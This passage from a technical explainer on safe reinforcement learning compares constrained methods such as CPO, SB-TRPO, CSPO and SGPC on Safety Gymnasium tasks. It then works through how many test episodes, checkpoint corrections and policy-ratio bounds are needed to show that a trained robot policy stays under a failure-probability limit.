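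Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks that many of the studies in this field use. Each method learned from 40 human demonstrations per task, with three random seeds. In CarButton, a car has to press buttons while avoiding hazards:

| Policy | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard algorithm with no constraint | 19.49 | 299.27 |
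| VICRL, which infers the constraints from demonstrations | −14.12 | 34.65 |
| SafeQIL | −3.81 | 70.11 |
| Human demonstrator | 14.11 | 0 |

VICRL cut the cost by 88% but failed the task. SafeQIL cut it by about three quarters and lost less return, but its cost varied widely between seeds and its return was still negative. Safety does not explain these low returns, because the human had zero cost, which meets any threshold, and earned 28 units more return than VICRL.

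In another task, PointCircle, VICRL earned a reward of 26.29 at a cost of 5.49, while the human earned 24.28 at a cost of zero. VICRL shows no sign of a large avoidable loss of reward there.

### Learning to avoid the task

An agent can also do badly because it stops exploring before it finds behaviour that is both safe and rewarding. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows how this can happen with CPO, a widely used constrained method that changes the policy in small steps. If any policies within one step meet the cost limit, CPO chooses the most rewarding one. If none do, it takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as much as possible and ignores the reward.

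Wagner and colleagues give an example that can be pictured as a robot at the door of a room. The robot can enter or turn away. Inside, it can take a harmful action or a harmless one that earns a reward. The best policy is to always enter and take the harmless action. But early in training the robot sometimes takes the harmful one, so entering more often raises the expected cost. They prove that, with a cost limit of zero, CPO never increases the probability of entering. A robot that enters 10% of the time before training will still enter at most 10% of the time afterwards. Its cost falls to zero, but it earns at most a tenth of the best return.

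SB-TRPO asks for less safety progress at each step. It calculates the largest cost reduction possible in one step and requires only a fraction β of it, normally 75%. The rest of the step can go towards reward. In practice, it mixes two candidate steps, one that is best for cost and one that is best for reward. If the first would lower the cost by 2 and the second would raise it by 1, the required reduction is 1.5. A mixture of 83% of the first and 17% of the second achieves it:

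0.83 × (−2) + 0.17 × 1 ≈ −1.5

If the step that is best for reward lowers the cost by 1.5 or more, SB-TRPO takes that step alone. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, an exact version of the method converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best return among policies with that cost.

The SB-TRPO paper compares its method with ten others on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, using a cost limit of zero and five random seeds. It reports the share of episodes with no violation, which is closer to δ-safety than the usual average cost. It also reports "safe reward", the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

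| Task | CPO: safe episodes | CPO: safe reward | SB-TRPO: safe episodes | SB-TRPO: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 0.96 | 99% | 7.5 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 99% | −3.8 | 98% | 48 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 880 | 100% | 860 |
| Car Push | 93% | −1.3 | 71% | 0.38 |
| Point Goal | 86% | −1.3 | 68% | 1.6 |

The first two rows clearly show avoidable loss, since SB-TRPO earned far more at almost the same level of safety. In Car Circle, the car earns most by driving fast around a large circle without crossing a boundary. Videos show the CPO car moving back and forth near the centre, where it is safe but earns little. In Swimmer Velocity, the CPO robot sometimes stayed in place or moved backwards. But in Hopper Velocity, CPO did as well as SB-TRPO, so recovery steps do not always trap the agent.

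The last two rows are harder to interpret because SB-TRPO was also less safe. CPO may have had to give up some reward there to be safer. Even so, CPO's policy did worse in Point Goal than a robot that never moved, which would score about zero because the reward depends on progress towards the goal.

Raising CPO's cost limit from 0 to 15 helps separate the two explanations. In Point Goal, CPO's share of safe episodes fell to 69%, almost the same as SB-TRPO's, and its safe reward rose to 0.29. SB-TRPO's safe reward was 1.6 at that level of safety, so some of CPO's loss was avoidable. In Car Circle, the looser limit raised CPO's safe reward to 8.3, but only 54% of episodes were safe. A designer who loosens the limit to make up for poor learning may therefore give up a lot of safety for a return that a better algorithm could nearly match under the original limit.

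SB-TRPO is meant for training in simulation and does not limit accidents during that training. If an agent that must also stay safe while learning only pursues reward, it may never gather the data needed to show that the best policy is safe. This is why ActSafe and SOOPER also seek out uncertain situations.

### Multipliers that overshoot

Multiplier methods adjust λ, the penalty weight on risk, by trial and error, and it may keep oscillating instead of settling. The delivery robot example shows how much return this can lose, even if the robot knows every risk exactly and immediately adopts the best policy for the current λ.

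Suppose the limit is 0.05, and λ starts at 0 and changes at each update by 10,000 times the risk minus the limit. The robot first takes the short route, with a risk of 0.10, so λ rises to 500. Since 500 is above 400, the robot then stays at the depot. Its risk is 0, so λ falls back to 0 and the cycle repeats. The average risk is exactly 0.05, but the average return is 5 instead of 6.67. If training ends while λ is 500, the final policy is to stay at the depot forever.

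With a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000, λ settles into a cycle between 30 and 110. The robot takes the short route in four rounds out of nine and the long route in the other five. On average this matches the best policy, but the policy in any single round is either too risky or too cautious.

In practice, the policy takes many updates to respond to a change in λ, and λ keeps rising in the meantime, so it may be far too high by the time the policy is safe. A cost limit of zero makes this worse. Wagner and colleagues point out that the cost can then never be below the limit, so λ can never come down. If accidents early in training push λ too high, the agent remains too cautious.

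Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a correction that acts as soon as the policy exceeds its limit, without waiting for the multiplier λ to adjust. For a given excess, the correction is smaller when the cost is more sensitive to changes in the policy. If the cost is 2 units over the limit and falls by 4 units for each unit of change in the policy's parameters, the limit is about 0.5 units away. If it falls by half a unit, the limit is about 4 units away. CSPO moves a fixed fraction of this distance, for example 30%. An ordinary multiplier instead pushes hardest where the cost changes fastest, which is where the policy is most likely to overshoot. The correction disappears once the policy is within the limit, so it does not change which policy is best.

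A policy can keep its cost close to the limit and still do its task badly. CPPO-PID uses a more elaborate rule to keep the multiplier steady, and in the Safety Gymnasium task CarGoal it had an average cost of 24.6 against a limit of 25. Its return was only 6.23, while CSPO had a return of 27.11 at a cost of 24.0. Across nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with the same limit and five seeds, CSPO had the best return within the limit on most tasks, including all four navigation tasks.

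On HalfCheetah, CSPO had a return of 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, while several other methods had returns over 2,700 within the same cost limit. One of them, C-TRPO, had almost the same cost as CSPO, so greater caution does not explain CSPO's lower return.

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) suggests two reasons why multiplier methods do badly near the limit. When the policy becomes safe, the multiplier λ falls, and optimizing for reward makes the policy unsafe again. The agent also spends so little time in the safe region that its estimates of reward there may be unreliable.

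SGPC intervenes during training whenever the agent's predicted cost exceeds the limit. It samples small random changes to the action and looks for a nearby action with a lower predicted excess. A second multiplier then pulls the policy towards that action. This multiplier rises while corrections are needed and keeps its value when they stop, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again. Unlike a shield, SGPC changes only what the policy learns and does not replace the agent's actions.

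Liu, Zhang and Cong tested SGPC on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25, running 500 evaluation episodes for each method and task. On Walker2d, a walking robot with a speed limit, the SAC algorithm with an ordinary multiplier had a return of 921 and exceeded the limit with an average cost of 27.1. Adding SGPC roughly tripled the return to 2,831 and reduced the cost to 1.5. On PointGoal, a method called CVPO had a return of 26.8 at a cost of 24.9. SGPC's return was less than 5% lower, at 25.6, and its cost was 12.6, about half the limit.

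### How to tell which kind of loss it is

Unused allowance is the easiest sign of avoidable loss to check. The best feasible policy spends its allowance where risk buys the most return, so the price of risk never rises as the limit gets looser. The avoidable loss is therefore at least

(price of risk at the limit) × (unused allowance)

A delivery robot that always takes the long route under a risk limit of 0.05 leaves 0.04 of the allowed risk unused. At 66.7 units of reward per unit of risk, the unused risk is worth 2.67, which is exactly the reward the robot loses. For a robot that stays at the depot, the same calculation gives 3.33, but the true loss is 6.67 because the first percentage point of risk is worth much more than each of the others.

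Unused allowance does not matter if loosening the limit would not raise the best achievable return. With δ = 0.20, the robot can take the short route every time and leave half the allowance unused without losing any return. A designer who sees a low cost therefore also needs to estimate how much return a looser limit would add. One way is to train again with a slightly looser limit and compare the returns, although this works only if the algorithm comes close to the best policy both times.

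A policy can also use its whole risk allowance and still earn less than it could. Suppose the city also has an underpass that the delivery robot has never tried, with a return of 9 and a risk of 0.02. By mixing the short and long routes, the robot uses its whole 5% allowance and earns 6.67. If it knew about the underpass, it could earn more than 9 under the same limit.

Comparing the policy with the best known feasible one can reveal this kind of loss. If another policy meets the limit and has a higher return, at least the difference in return was avoidable. The comparison policy can come from another algorithm, a person, the agent's own backup, or the same algorithm trained under a different limit. When Liu, Zhang and Cong tightened the limit on PointGoal from 25 to 15, SGPC's cost fell from 12.6 to 4.1 and its return fell from 25.6 to 19.4. The policies trained under the looser limit already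 had an average cost below 15, so the tighter limit did not require the drop in return, which came from the training.

| Task and method | Cost limit | Cost and return | Better feasible result | Avoidable loss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal, CPPO-PID | 25 | 24.6 and 6.23 | CSPO: 24.0 and 27.11 | 20.9 |
| HalfCheetah, CSPO | 25 | 15.5 and 2,008 | FOCOPS: 20.3 and 2,871 | 863 |
| PointGoal, SGPC | 25 | 12.6 and 25.6 | CVPO: 24.9 and 26.8 | 1.2 |
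| PointGoal, SGPC | 15 | 4.1 and 19.4 | SGPC trained with a limit of 25: 12.6 and 25.6 | 6.2 |

These figures are averages over a few training runs, so small differences such as the 1.2 could be due to chance. The two policies also have to be tested on the same task with the same definition of cost. A return of 27 in one version of a task is hard to compare with a return of 20 in a version with different hazards or shorter episodes.

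In a small environment with known probabilities, linear programming gives the best feasible return exactly, so the designer can calculate both the avoidable and the unavoidable loss. For a robot that learns with a neural network, the designer can usually compare its policy only with the best known one. This comparison can show that some loss was avoidable, but not that the rest is unavoidable, because there may be a better feasible policy that nobody has found.

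## How can one check that a trained policy is δ-safe?

Once a policy has finished training, a designer can test it by running it for many episodes and counting the failures. This works for a neural network of any size, because the designer only has to run the policy and recognise a failure. But small risks take many episodes to detect. A policy that fails once in 100 episodes on average has about a 60% chance of completing 50 without a failure.

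### How many episodes a test needs

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent episode, it completes n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. For any p above δ, this is less than (1 − δ)^n. The designer therefore chooses n so that

(1 − δ)^n ≤ 0.05

and accepts the policy only if it never fails. A policy that exceeds the limit then has at most a 5% chance of passing. This 5% is the test's confidence error, and the designer can choose it separately from δ.

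| Limit δ | Episodes without a failure, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

The number is always close to 3/δ. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the equivalent rule that after n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/n.

*ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) presents a software tool that calculates how many runs are needed and carries them out. In one of its trials on small grid worlds, an agent on a frozen lake was allowed to exceed its time limit in 0.1% of runs but did so in about 0.2%. The test of 2,995 runs detected the excess in 99 of 100 repetitions.

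Checking that a policy's failure probability is at most δ takes far fewer episodes than estimating that probability precisely. Estimating it to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 episodes under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error.

A policy that passes a test at 95% confidence can have much less than a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose one of 100 trained policies never fails and the other 99 each have a failure risk just above 1%. About five of those 99 will pass a test of 299 episodes, so most of the policies that pass will be unsafe.

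A safe policy can also fail the test. With a limit of 5%, the delivery robot's long route has a risk of only 1%, but it gets through 59 trips without a fall only 55% of the time. A designer can avoid rejecting so many good policies by allowing some failures in a longer test. With a limit of 1%, one failure is acceptable in 473 episodes. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, calculate the numbers for a limit of 5% at 90% confidence:

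| Failures | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The closer a policy's risk is to the limit, the more episodes the designer needs to show that it is below.

The designer has to choose the number of episodes and allowed failures in advance. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes when early results look promising, but this weakens the guarantee unless the designer corrects for it. For example, a designer might plan 299 episodes, see one failure, and then run another 174. A policy with a 1% risk can now pass with either no failures in 299 episodes or one failure in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

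Each episode must also cover the whole period that the claim covers. Runs of 100 steps provide no direct evidence about step 101.

### Choosing among checkpoints

Training usually produces many checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different stages. If a designer tests 20 of them and keeps one that passes, the 5% error rate no longer applies. If all 20 have a risk just above 1%, each has a 5% chance of passing the 299-episode test, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

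A simple correction divides the 5% among the checkpoints, which leaves 0.25% for each. The required number of episodes is then the smallest n for which

0.99^n ≤ 0.05/20

which is 597 instead of 299. By the union bound, the chance that any unsafe checkpoint passes is at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. The number of episodes per checkpoint grows slowly, and even 1,000 checkpoints would need only 986 each. But testing all 20 can take up to 11,940 episodes in total.

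It usually takes fewer episodes to choose a checkpoint first and then test only that one on new episodes. The choice can use any data, and the final test still needs only 299 episodes. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses ten episodes to choose a checkpoint from each training run and 1,000 to evaluate it. The proof in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) also requires fixing the policy first, then drawing the test's starting states independently of training and model selection.

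Testing the runner-up after the chosen checkpoint fails adds a second chance of accepting an unsafe policy, so a designer who wants to allow two attempts needs 368 episodes for each.

### Why an average cost is not enough

Benchmark papers usually report an average cost over a few training runs, each with a different random seed. One can't tell from this average how often episodes contain a violation, because policies with the same average cost can have very different violation probabilities.

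In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the cost of trained policies' worst episodes. On a Safety Gymnasium navigation task with a cost budget of 25, CPO had an average cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. Those episodes accounted for almost three quarters of the total cost.

A policy's average cost can fall while violations become more common. GS and colleagues ran one navigation policy for 10,000 episodes with accurate sensors and another 10,000 with noisy ones. The noise lowered the average cost from 29.3 to 26.1, but the share of episodes with a cost above 100 rose from 2.1% to 8.2%.

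Averaging over seeds can also hide a risky policy, because each seed produces a different one. If three policies have risks of 0%, 0% and 3%, the average is 1%, but a designer who deploys the third gets a risk of 3%. Three seeds are also too few to show much about the training method. Even if all three policies were known for certain to be safe, the method could still produce an unsafe one up to 63% of the time, by the same 95% calculation as before.

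Benchmark authors could fix much of this by reporting, for each policy, the number of test episodes and how many contained a failure.

### Extending a test to a new policy

Any further training changes the policy, so the old test no longer applies directly. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, show how to reuse it if the new policy is similar enough to the old one. Suppose tests have shown that a base policy fails with probability at most ε. Let ρ be a number such that, in every state, the new policy is at most ρ times as likely as the base policy to take any given action. Then, over an episode of T steps,

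P(new policy fails) ≤ ε · ρ^T

A run's probability is the probability of its starting state times the probabilities of its actions and transitions. Changing the policy affects only the T action probabilities, and each can grow by a factor of at most ρ. Each run that ends in failure therefore becomes at most ρ^T times as likely, so the total probability of failure also grows by a factor of at most ρ^T. The designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, as long as they stay the same.

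For the delivery robot, which makes only one choice, the bound is fairly tight. If the base policy takes the short route 10% of the time and the long route otherwise, its risk is 1.9%. A new policy that takes the short route 20% of the time has ρ = 2, so the bound is 3.8%, compared with a true risk of 2.8%. If the base policy never took the short route, ρ would be infinite for any new policy that sometimes did.

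The bound loosens quickly as episodes get longer. The next table assumes a base policy with a risk of at most 1%.

| Steps per episode | Bound with ρ = 1.01 | Bound with ρ = 1.1 | Largest ρ for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.6% | 1.175 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 6.7% | 1.084 |
| 50 | 1.6% | No guarantee | 1.033 |
| 100 | 2.7% | No guarantee | 1.016 |
| 500 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 1.003 |

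With 500 steps, the probability of an action that the base policy takes half the time can rise to only about 50.2%. The formula assumes that every change makes failure more likely, but many changes have no effect on safety or improve it.

Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in time without entering a hazard. They ran the base policy about 10,000 times, which gave an upper limit of 0.9% on its risk. To keep the bound useful, they made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and shortened the episodes to 21 steps. At each step, the robot used the policy closest to the new one among those that satisfied the ratio constraint.

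With ρ = 1.12, the guaranteed limit on the risk was already about 10%, and the robot reached its goal only 2% sooner. At about ρ = 1.25, the formula no longer guaranteed anything. But when the researchers tested each new policy directly for 1,000 episodes, the upper limit on the risk stayed at about 2.5% over this whole range. The limit for the unchanged base policy was also about 2.5% in this smaller test, so the changes had little visible effect on safety.

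The researchers also tried ρ = 100, far beyond the range of the guarantee. A policy trained with the ratio limit in place reached the goal 14% sooner than the base policy, and its tested limit was still about 2.5%. Another policy, trained without regard to safety and restricted only afterwards, was 19% faster but failed much more often.

Direct testing gave much better bounds here, but it requires running the new policy. The ratio bound applies before the first run, so it can limit the risk of testing or further training.

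### Testing inside a learned model

Another way to use fewer real episodes is to simulate them. In approximate model-based shielding, the agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. Before acting, the agent uses this model to simulate many possible n-step futures and counts how many satisfy the safety formula. If too few do, a backup policy takes over. Goodall and Belardinelli extended this method to continuous environments in 2024.

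This count is only an estimate, so the shield needs a margin. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced the method, requires the estimated share of safe futures to be at least 1 − Δ + ε, where Δ is the tolerated risk and ε is the largest error in the estimate. With Δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, at least 96% of the simulated futures must be safe.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove how many simulations this takes. If the model is perfect, the estimate is within ε of the truth with probability 1 − α when the number of simulated futures is at least

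ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, this is about 18,400. If the model is slightly wrong, half of ε has to cover its errors, and the number rises to about 74,000. The KL divergence, which measures the difference between the model and reality, must also be at most ε²/(2n²) in every state. For a lookahead of n = 10 steps, the model's probability for any set of next states can therefore be off by at most 0.05 percentage points.

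Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this assumption is strong and that the agent may have to explore the whole environment thoroughly before it holds. Running more simulations cannot correct for errors in the model. For example, if the model predicts that ice is not slippery, the robot will cross it safely in all 74,000 simulations.

Even with an accurate model, the theorem covers only one check, from one state, over the next n steps. At α = 0.05, an episode with 1,000 checks could have up to 50 wrong ones on average. When a check fails, the agent is safe only if the backup policy has already learned to avoid danger, which the theorem does not guarantee.

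In the experiments, agents learned to navigate from camera images. On the simplest task, the three shielded versions had between 9,400 and 13,900 violations during training, compared with 25,000 for a method with a Lagrange multiplier. The shielded versions had slightly lower returns. The shield reduced violations, but thousands remained, so these agents did not have the accurate model and reliable backup that the guarantee assumes.

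After training, a designer can avoid relying on the model by testing the shield, backup and learned policy as a single policy in real episodes.

### What the result depends on

A test counts only the failures that a person or sensor labels. If a collision sensor misses half of all collisions, 299 episodes without an alarm support an upper limit of about 2% on the collision rate, not 1%. A designer who knows how often the sensor misses can compensate with a longer test, and supporting the 1% limit here would take 598 episodes without an alarm. A longer test does not help with a type of harm that has no label, because the test never counts it.

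To look for such harm, people can review recordings of episodes that passed. If they find no failures in 299 randomly chosen recordings, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of passing episodes that contain an overlooked failure, provided the reviewers would recognise one. The definition of failure can also include doing nothing useful. GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure if its cost is too high or the agent does not complete its task. One of their simulated cars exceeded its cost budget in 3.7% of episodes but failed by this broader definition in 13.7%.

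A test result may not hold under conditions that differ from those of the test. For example, a delivery robot that passes its test in summer may fail on ice. In GS and colleagues' experiments, the navigation policy from the earlier example failed in 2.9% of episodes under normal conditions. Noise in its actions made almost no difference, but sensor noise raised the failure rate to 25%.

They therefore test each policy under several levels of noise and report the conditions under which it passes. With nine combinations, they divide the confidence error by nine, for the same reason as with checkpoints. These tests cover only those combinations, so a designer still has to predict which changes will matter.

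If the robot will work in many different places, the designer can draw the test environments at random. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a guarantee for the next episode in a new environment requires independently chosen environments, with one run in each. For a delivery robot that will move to a new city, 299 trips in one city cannot replace one trip in each of 299 cities.

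Cloete and colleagues' theorem can also cover limited changes to the environment. If no starting state becomes more than twice as likely, the bound on the risk doubles. If no transition's probability rises by more than 1% of its original value, the bound over 100 steps grows by a factor of 2.7. The theorem gives no guarantee if something that was impossible in the old environment can happen in the new one.

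Unlike many methods for safe learning, testing the finished policy directly requires no prior beliefs, known safe policy or model of the dangers. But it can be expensive, because tests of a dangerous route wreck robots, and sending 299 rovers to Mars is not feasible. In such cases, the designer has to rely partly on a model. Measuring the most important parts of the real system, such as how well the wheels grip on a slope, can at least show whether the model's predictions are accurate.

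### Severity and who bears the risk

Under a limit on the probability of failure, a scratched bumper and an injured pedestrian each count as one failure. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead reports both how often episodes exceed the cost limit and by how much on average when they do. Tetteh and Fleming use the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which was 139 for CPO. Both measures require the designer to put different harms on a single scale.

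The designer can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm, such as 1% for damage to the robot and 0.001% for injury to a person. Verifying the stricter limit would take about 300,000 episodes without an injury, so for rare and severe harms the designer usually also needs evidence from models or from the robot's construction, such as a top speed too low to injure anyone.

A policy can also meet an overall limit while exposing some people to much more risk than others. Suppose the limit is 1% and 1% of all deliveries end in an accident, but every accident happens on one steep street that receives 2% of the deliveries. Half of the deliveries on that street then end in an accident.

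The designer can apply the limit to each area separately. With five areas and a total confidence error of 5%, each area needs 459 trips without a failure, or 2,295 altogether. Testing by area protects the residents of the steep street only if the designer thinks to test that street separately. It also treats everyone within an area alike, although a child or a person in a wheelchair may be less able to avoid the robot.
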